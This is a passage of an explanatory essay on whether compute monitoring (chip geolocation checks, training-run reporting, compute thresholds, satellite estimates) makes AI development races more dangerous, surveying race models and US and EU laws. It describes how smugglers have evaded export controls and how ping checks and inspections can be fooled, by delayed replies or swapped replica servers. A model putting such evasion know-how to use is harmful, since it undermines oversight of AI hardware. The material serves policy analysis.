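# When better compute monitoring could make AI development competition more dangerous

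## What compute monitoring is and what it reveals

Compute is the computing resources used to build or run AI, and compute monitoring is any system that lets outsiders learn where AI chips are, how their owners use them, or how large a training run is. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Large runs now take more than 10^25 FLOP. Governments want monitoring mostly to catch smuggled chips and to decide which models fall under safety rules, and some researchers also want to use it to check compliance with future international agreements on AI. As a side effect, however, developers who learn from monitoring where they and their rivals stand in a race may take more risks to win.

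Suppose two companies are each training a model they expect to beat everything on the market, and neither knows how far along the other is. Both plan months of safety tests before release. A new law then requires every developer to report how much compute its largest training run used, and the regulator publishes the figures, which are 3 × 10^26 operations for one company and 10^26 for the other. The company with the smaller run now has grounds to think it is losing. It might drop half its tests to catch up, or keep them all because it decides it can't catch up. The company with the larger run might relax, or it might hurry because its rival is closer than it had hoped.

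The leader in such a race is the developer or state that is ahead, and the laggard is the one behind. The worry that either will hurry assumes a safety-performance trade-off, in which competitors slow themselves down by spending effort on safety. If testing took no time or money, no competitor would have a reason to skip it after learning of a rival's progress.

If the law instead had the regulator publish only whether each company had stayed under an agreed limit of 10^26 operations, each company would learn whether the other was cheating, but not who was ahead. This is information about conduct, meaning what a rival is doing, such as whether it has stopped or kept to a limit. The published figures gave information about position, meaning how far ahead or behind a rival is. A single number can provide both kinds of information. For example, with that limit in place, a report of 3 × 10^26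 operations would reveal both a breach and a lead.

People who have studied AI races disagree about whether compute monitoring makes them more dangerous. Some think it does, because competitors who know who is ahead have more reason to cut safety. Others think it makes them safer, because a developer that can see a rival stop can stop too without falling behind. Still others think the effect depends on how close the race is and how bad each competitor thinks it would be for the other to win.

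### Why chips can be watched at all

AI chips are easier to track than algorithms or training data, which are files that a company can copy without anyone noticing. Each chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in buildings that draw as much power as a town. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), just a handful of companies design and fabricate the most advanced chips.

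Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from the designer, Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or through a few large distributors. Those distributors also sell to small resellers scattered around the world. At each sale, a chip could go somewhere its export licence does not allow.

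### Chip location checks

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map the routes, which include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

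The estimate is uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which establish only a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of the traffic remains hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. Estimates of Chinese developers' compute therefore have a fivefold range for the smuggled part.

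Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of finding out where a chip is: visiting it, having it mailed in, inspecting it by video, running inventory software, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all their criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

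A ping-based check works because no signal outruns light. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that only that chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. IAPS therefore gives the bound as

D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest distance in kilometres at which the chip can be. Say a cloud company in Singapore has bought chips on condition that they stay there. A landmark in Singapore gets its answer after a round trip of 4 milliseconds, so T is 2 and the chip lies within 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and a signal from there would need about 10 milliseconds each way. Wherever exactly the chip is, it is not on Hainan or anywhere further north in China. With several landmarks the regulator can draw several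 circles and look where they overlap, a method that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets out along with statistical refinements.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one shows very little, because internet traffic takes detours and an owner can deliberately delay the answer. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Radio and satellite links are also faster than fibre, so a regulator who wants a maximum distance that holds for any type of link has to assume that signals travel 300 km per millisecond. The Singapore chip could then be up to 600 km away, which still rules out China. In places closer to a prohibited country, the larger radius would include some of that country's territory. IAPS expected compliant chips to fail the stricter test often, perhaps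 in more than half of cases.

Precision is modest at best. IAPS puts it at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and how the landmarks are spread, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles. An owner who delayed replies could probably hide a move of about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland to Kaliningrad in Russia. Estimates of how soon the checks could be running also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but two to four years off, while Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that would take about one year.

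Sending inspectors has weaknesses too. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that before an inspection, the men shipped the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

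The proposed Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind for advanced chips that go abroad. The draft's options are facility inspections, company attestation, or a ping, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could carry out such checks, though they put nothing in writing.

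Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses and has a year from enactment to impose. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman also objects that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give an owner time to move things before inspectors arrive.

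Congress was negotiating the Act in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported a day later that his was the last approval negotiators needed to attach the Act and two other export bills. The text of the defence package had not yet appeared, so the Act is close to becoming law but not yet law.

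On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider push on export compliance. The tool combines readings from the servers with signal delay and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

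A rival would learn very little about position from the checks themselves. Under the committee's text, a company must tell the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to check chips over mobile networks, points out that existing ping schemes and Nvidia's own tool return only whether the chip is inside or outside its authorised region. This information is almost entirely about conduct, so someone who read every such report would learn which buyers break their licences but almost nothing about whose models are better.

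The records that build up around the checks could show where much of the world's compute outside the United States is located. Section 6(c) of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a list of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the list to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. IAPS notes that a large cluster of chips in one region may be a sign of training and would allow a rough estimate of the model's size. American agencies already hold some of this information. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, and the filings go to the export office, the Census Bureau and customs but are not public. Some approved foreign data centres must also submit inventory reports twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald caution that the export filings add up what exporters have shipped over time and do not show what is on site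 today.

A location registry would give the US government information about chips abroad. Washington could then better estimate how far behind a foreign developer is, while that developer would learn nothing new about American ones. In the imagined case at the start, by contrast, both companies read the same table.

### Training-run reporting

Under reporting rules, developers tell the government the size of a training run directly. A developer can calculate this from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve, and the number of seconds they run. It can also calculate it from the model, because training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text it reads. Governments ask for a report because both methods need facts that only the developer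 has.

The broadest such rule was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

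No large government has come closer to the imagined law. Reports of planned training runs would have shown officials which company was about to take the lead, months before any release. But the reports stayed with the government, and companies had no right to see each other's. If the reports had leaked, or if officials had passed hints to a favoured firm, the information would have revealed companies' relative positions in the race.

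The European Union's AI Act also lets regulators obtain the number of operations used in training, but in confidence. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to draw up technical documentation that includes the computing resources and time that training took. (Many open-source models are exempt unless they count as posing systemic risk.) Companies must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and the officials who read it must keep it confidential. Companies must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, but it does not have to include the operation count.

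### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty or an agreed limit applies. Checking a training run against the threshold shows only whether its operation count exceeds that number.

The EU's threshold is 10^25. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it, so officials may hear of a large run before it ends. The Act also tells the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A competitor who finds a model on the list can usually infer that its training took more than 10^25 operations. It cannot tell whether the figure was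 just over the line or a hundred times higher. (The Commission can also put a model on the list for other reasons.)

American states have set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that covers its intended uses and summarises the risk assessments. The law does not require them to publish the operation count. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and, on a separate schedule, summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. The law exempts both from public-records requests.

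Competitors would most like to see the last of these, since a company that assesses the dangers of an unreleased model reveals that it has one. The legislature kept this information about a developer's competitive position from the public, but made information about its conduct public. Still, a rival reading a developer's framework learns only what the developer has said it will do. The incident reports, which would show how well it kept those commitments, stay with the state.

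New York's RAISE Act, which also uses the 10^26 figure, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state has already opened registration, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its safety framework, which the framework alone can't show.

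None of these laws would give either imagined company the other's exact figure, although some AI companies have proposed publishing more about their own compute use.

### Estimates from outside

Rivals can learn about a developer's compute without waiting for a regulator, because data centres are large, hot and slow to build. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it shows how much heat a site must shed, and so how much power its chips can draw.

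An analyst who knows a site's power capacity can easily estimate how large a training run it could support. A 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 Nvidia chips of the generation introduced in 2022, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the site can perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days of training, more than twice the American threshold. Newer chips perform more operations with the same power, so an analyst who guesses the wrong generation will get the estimate badly wrong.

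The result is a ceiling on what one site could train in that time. A photograph of the roof doesn't show whether the owner is training a model, serving customers or waiting for parts, and compute is an unreliable guide to how capable a model is. Still, any developer willing to pay for pictures can get a rough idea of a rival's position. Pictures reveal much less about conduct, such as whether a company has kept a promise to stop a training run, because the building would draw much the same power if the company had switched its chips to serving customers. Some of the information that might frighten a lagging developer is therefore already public, but getting the information that might reassure it requires inspectors, reports or checks on the chips.

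## The case that showing who is ahead raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the argument that information about teams' positions makes a race more dangerous. The paper was written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities can take more risk, even when the information is accurate and nobody has learned how to build anything new.

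A harm of this kind is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk from spreading true information. Many of his examples involve an opponent who gets stronger, such as an army whose spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon. In the race model, information about the teams' capabilities changes only how much safety they are willing to give up, not the capabilities themselves. Bostrom also warns that his catalogue does not weigh such harms against the benefits of information. The race model doesn't either, since it includes no smuggled chips or treaty violations that monitoring could detect.

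### How the race works

Armstrong and colleagues model two teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. This number is drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, the capability range, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins and builds its AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk.

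A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If its rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a team regards its rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

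The capability range determines how much a team can achieve by cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 4, the teams' capabilities differ by more than 1 point in over half of races, and the weaker team cannot win those races even with no precautions. If μ is 0.5, cutting corners can make up for any difference in capability.

The teams choose their safety levels simultaneously and never observe each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. The three versions of the model differ only in what the teams know about capability, so the results cover information about position but not about conduct, such as proof that a rival has stopped.

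### Three levels of information

Suppose neither team knows even its own capability. Both then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. Against this, a disaster becomes more likely by ε in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. Gain and cost balance at s = μ/(2e), which gives

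disaster risk = 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 once μ reaches 2e.

A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Under private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. It wins if the rival has less, which has probability x/μ. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom pays for a cut in safety, while a strong team expects to win and has to live with the result. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = kx. By cutting ε, a team overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself, and gains ε × ekx/(μ(1 − k)). The cut costs it ε × x/μ. These are equal when k = 1/(1 + e), so a team's safety is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all the possible winners gives

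disaster risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) while μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) above that.

Under public information, both teams know each other's capabilities and the gap between them, Δ. Suppose the leader has a capability of 3.9, the laggard has 3.7, and enmity is 1. If the leader were completely safe, its score would be 2.9. The laggard could beat that with a safety level just under 0.8, and would prefer to, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it and winning gives it an almost 80% chance of success. So the leader lowers its safety, the laggard responds by lowering its own further, and this continues until the laggard takes no precautions and has a score of 3.7. The leader can still win with a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster.

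The same reasoning works for any gap. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to go below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stops competing once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, and the leader has no reason to go lower. If the gap is as large as e or larger, the leader can be completely safe. Averaging over all possible gaps gives

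disaster risk = 1 − μ/(3e) while μ is below e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) above that.

The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

### When knowing more is worse

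Risk is lowest in every row when developers have no information, but no monitoring policy could restore that ignorance, because developers already have some idea of their own capability. A law that made the size of training runs public would mostly move developers from private towards public information. With an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 4, going from private to public information nearly triples the risk.

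The increase comes from strong teams. With those values, only teams with a capability below 2 cut safety under private information. The winner is below 2 only if both teams are, which happens in a quarter of races. Under public information, the leader cuts safety whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens in 44% of races, and it cuts more deeply. The average risk in those races is 52%, compared with 33% under private information in the races where both teams are weak. The teams at 3.9 and 3.7 would both have been completely safe if neither had known the other's capability.

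With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 1, public information is safer than private information. Under private information, even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, sets its safety at only 0.67 because it can't be sure how far ahead it is. Under public information, the leader can see the size of its lead, and it takes no risk in the quarter of races where that lead is at least 0.5.

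Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by how fast each danger shrinks as the capability range, μ, grows and capability matters more. Private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Public information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. So for any enmity above zero, public information is more dangerous once μ is large enough. The two risks are equal at a μ of about 1.7 when enmity is 0.5, and at about 4.1 when it is 0.1. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private.

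Adding competitors widens the gap in risk between private and public information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 4, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk under private information, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. Under public information, the risk rises from 12.0% to 26.5% because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

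The leader reacts to the size of the gap. If compute were a good measure of capability, a regulator that published every developer's operation count would provide nearly the same information that is public in the model. The EU's list of AI models with systemic risk would fall far short of that because it gives no operation counts.

### Pressed leaders and gambling laggards

What Armstrong and colleagues showed differs from the danger of disclosure that people often describe, in which a developer learns that it is losing, decides it has nothing left to lose, and takes a reckless shortcut. This may well happen, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes officials who could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they find lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

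In the public-information case of *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the laggard sets its safety at (1 − e) times the leader's, but it never wins. Because it never builds its AI, its greater recklessness matters only as a threat. Any disaster comes from a capable leader that cut its own precautions because a rival was close behind.

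A laggard that is far behind does no harm in this model. If the leader has a capability of 3 and the laggard 1.5, again with an enmity of 1, the leader scores 2 while being completely safe. The laggard can't get above 1.5 even with no precautions, so no gamble would help it. The team that comes closest to gambling is the weak one under private information. With a capability of 0.5, it sets its safety at 0.25 because it will rarely win and so rarely face the consequences. But it does this knowing that it is weak, without having learned anything about its rival.

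The two mechanisms lead to opposite advice about publishing evidence of a wide gap. If the main danger is a leader under pressure, publishing makes the race safer because the leader can see that it has time for its tests. If the main danger is a laggard that gambles, publishing could set off the gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the gambling pattern among human participants, so the model alone cannot settle which danger is greater. The model also leaves out one-sided knowledge, such as a chip registry would give Washington, because it assumes that both sides know any public information.

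In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes what a leader under pressure might have to give up. He imagines that designing and testing a way to control a finished AI system takes another six months. A developer two years ahead could do that work and stay ahead, but one two months ahead would have to choose between the work and its lead. The same goes for safety measures that make a system slower. Bostrom was mainly concerned that sharing code and algorithms would bring competitors closer together, which is a different problem from letting them find out how close they already are. He was undecided about openness regarding capabilities, which he thought would help society oversee AI and prepare for it but might make the race worse "in some models".

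### A rival that speeds up

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a newer model in which the laggard has more options. A laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but such findings are more common in advanced projects. A competitor who reads the warning can therefore infer that the laboratory has probably made progress, and may make its own next investment sooner.

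In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the competitor if the laboratory has reached a milestone and nothing if it hasn't. Once the danger is confirmed, the competitor loses 6 by speeding up, including its share of the added accident risk. It should therefore speed up if it thinks a milestone is at least 60% likely. Among laboratories that hold evidence of the danger, 70% have reached a milestone. If a rule made all of them publish that evidence, the competitor would speed up after every warning. If publishing is voluntary, the advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose, and the competitor allows for this when it reads a warning. At one level of reward for reporting, it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

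This counts against compulsory disclosure in particular, because a duty to report removes the doubt that had held the competitor back. In the model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident, even after counting the competitor's response, as long as a laboratory's only reward for publishing is that others fix the danger. Ding also notes that if the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the competitor instead.

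Ding's real cases are suggestive at most. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards. Ding accepts that the public record can't show whether the disclosure caused the expansion. In a clearer case, OpenAI reported that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A company can evidently change course quickly on news about a rival, but neither case shows that anyone skipped a safety test.

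### What the result depends on

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the better score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption". When they include luck, they find that public information is safer than private unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. In the race between 3.9 and 3.7, the leader gives up four-fifths of its safety to stay just ahead. It would have much less reason to do so if the laggard might win by luck anyway.

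A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces the problem to a cliff in the payoffs. Where the higher score takes everything, a minute cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, and a competitor will always accept a minute extra risk in exchange for that. The post replaces the cliff with a slope. A developer should then move effort from safety to capability only if

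(relative fall in its chance of safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning and an 80% chance that their AI would be safe, and each values the other's safe victory half as much as its own. One of them could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of a tenth. By this rule, it should accept a relative fall in safety of at most about a twentieth, from 80% to 76%. That is much smaller than the fall to 20% in the race between 3.9 and 3.7.

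The post also offers a reason why ignorance helps in the original model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell where the line between winning and losing falls, so it has less to gain from a small cut in safety. If real races are already uncertain, hiding capabilities adds little uncertainty. One commenter concludes that it probably isn't a problem for teams to know somewhat more about each other, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value.

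The point about second place is weaker than it looks, because the model already accounts for it. At an enmity of 0.5, the loser keeps half the value of a safe victory, yet with a capability range of 4, public information is still more than twice as dangerous as private information. Letting the loser keep more makes the race safer but does not make disclosure harmless. The objection therefore rests mainly on uncertainty about who wins.

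The teams in the original model also choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes such static models from dynamic ones, in which firms watch each other's progress and respond, and laggards may become discouraged. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and a player who skips safety can suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. This gives each player a private reason to be careful. The original model lacks that reason because a disaster strikes everyone equally, and only after the race is over.

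Capability is also fixed in the model, so a team that discovers it is behind can respond only by cutting safety. A real developer could instead raise money, hire researchers or rent more chips. Those options would relieve some of the pressure to cut safety, although building a data centre takes much longer than cancelling a round of tests.

Another premise, that only the winner's safety counts, probably makes the race look safer than it is. Under that premise, the laggard at 3.7 adds no risk even though it has dropped every precaution. If its experiments could also cause a disaster, the risk would be higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, whatever the teams know, a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care.

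Finally, the teams cannot make agreements. Bova and colleagues add one, in which every team pledges part of its winnings to good causes. If all of them pledge half, and value those causes as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 effectively becomes 0.5. With a capability range of 4, the risk under public information then falls from 22.9% to 12.0%. In their model, teams that learned each other's capabilities rarely wanted to withdraw from such pledges, and often had more reason to join.

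Armstrong and colleagues saw that their result might count against such agreements. They suggest encouraging teams to keep what they know secret when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal, but add in a footnote that this secrecy "can interfere with trust building" and make agreements harder to reach. They do not model that effect, so their percentages include the harm openness does in a race but leave out how secrecy can hinder attempts to end one.

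## The case that monitoring lowers the danger

People who think monitoring makes an AI race safer argue that secrecy leads developers to plan for the worst, so accurate figures on a rival's progress would often calm them. They also argue that no developer will slow down first unless it can find out whether its rivals have followed, which requires information about their conduct.

### Planning for the worst

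Suppose a developer needs six months to test a new model. Its rival will release a competing model in either three months or eighteen, and the developer thinks both are equally likely. If it plans for the worst, it cuts the tests short. With a reliable report on the rival, it would cut them short only if the rival was three months away, so it would have a 50% chance of completing them.

Abiri (2025) applies this reasoning to states in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri argues that the mere belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations, because rivals "will act on rumors rather than facts". Abiri illustrates the danger with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China steals an American model, both countries speed up, and American officials draw up plans to strike data centres. A scenario shows only that such a chain of events is conceivable.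 The Navier–Stokes episode that Ding describes is better evidence that rumours can change a developer's plans.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives an economic version of the argument. Two competitors are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. If either deploys it and it goes wrong, both are ruined. Each therefore faces the same loss whether it goes first or second, and the size of that loss drops out of the comparison. A competitor that fears being beaten will deploy once the prize reaches

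I/π

where I is the cost of the investment and π is the probability that the AI is safe. A competitor with no rival would wait until the prize also covered its expected loss from ruin, D, which happens at

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If the investment costs 10, ruin costs 100 and the AI is 80% likely to be safe, a competitor under pressure deploys for a prize of at least 12.5, while one without a rival deploys only for at least 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If monitoring showed that a rival was years from deployment, the other side could act as if it had no rival, and so wait. Tan expects this restraint to end when one side gets close, because the side that is behind may see that it is about to lose and rush out an unsafe system. Tan argues for both effects in words, and the formulas have no term for what either side knows.

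Governments may also misjudge each other because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this comparison and warns that two states could go to war, each expecting to win. The same paper finds little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but says it might start if the idea of a race takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly warn that a country that races can wrongly convince its opponent that mutual restraint is impossible. In their most extreme example, a government considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system there. It might make this mistake because the rival has started to hide its work.

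Monitoring could prevent some of these mistakes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a partnership in which the United States and its allies developed frontier AI together could assure adversaries that there were no secret clusters or training runs. But the same partnership would keep China from buying or building the best chips. Even if Chinese officials learned that there was no hidden project, the known one might still alarm them.

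Whether accurate figures calm a developer depends on what it would have done without them. A developer unsure whether its rival is three or eighteen months away might run its full tests anyway and hope for eighteen. If it then learned that the figure was three, it would cancel them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams weigh every possibility by its probability, which is part of the reason ignorance appears so safe there. Governments have sometimes focused on the worst possibility instead, as American officials did when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. If developers do the same, secrecy is more dangerous than the model implies.

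### Why nobody wants to stop first

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such a pause is so hard to coordinate.

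A simple answer is that whoever pauses alone falls behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is positive and shows how much the rivalry matters. A country that pauses while its rival continues loses security for as long as the pause lasts. The formula has no term for disaster, so it explains why a lone pause is costly but not why both countries might want to pause together.

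*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide, at a set review date, whether to pause or secretly advance. Both would rather pause together than race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Before they decide, the leader can propose a level of monitoring, which the laggard can accept or refuse. If the laggard refuses, they race.

Monitoring helps if it catches a secret advance early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose it does so with probability q, and that a government caught advancing ends up in an open race. Pausing is then at least as good as cheating when

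q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

where T is the value of an advance that the rival never answers, C the value of a joint pause and R the value of a race. If these are 4, 3 and 2, monitoring has to catch half of all secret advances in time. If a race is worth only 1, it has to catch a third. The more dangerous both governments think a race would be, the less monitoring they need.

Those numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who stress that only their order matters. They use 4, 3 and 2 to represent the beliefs of people who favour racing, then lower the value of a race to 1 because of its risks. They also lower T from 4 to 3 because a lead in AI may not let a country dominate others. A government sure that its rival would hold back then gains nothing by racing, and q falls to zero. A government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. On this view, verification is mainly a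 way to build confidence that others are complying.

Catching a secret advance late may achieve little. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government that has already broken out cannot be stopped or punished. The paper adds that real deterrence would need more monitoring than its threshold, since a disaster might strike before a violation is detected and governments care less about distant penalties. Each side will also spend no more on monitoring than a joint pause is worth to it compared with a race.

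### How a visible stop can end a race

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model the decision as one that each competitor faces continuously. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does. After stopping, it keeps earning from what it has already built.

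While either firm continues, a disaster can occur at a rate λ, called the hazard, which depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk disappears only when both firms have stopped, so a firm that stops alone gives up further progress and still faces the risk.

When the hazard is low compared with the profits from further progress, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does, so monitoring makes no difference. Once the hazard is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop alone.

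With perfect monitoring, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that the technology then never passes a certain ceiling. They locate it by considering a firm that continues alone while its rival's technology stays fixed. Continuing raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage per unit of time, but exposes them to disaster at rate λ. The ceiling is the point where this percentage gain no longer exceeds λ.

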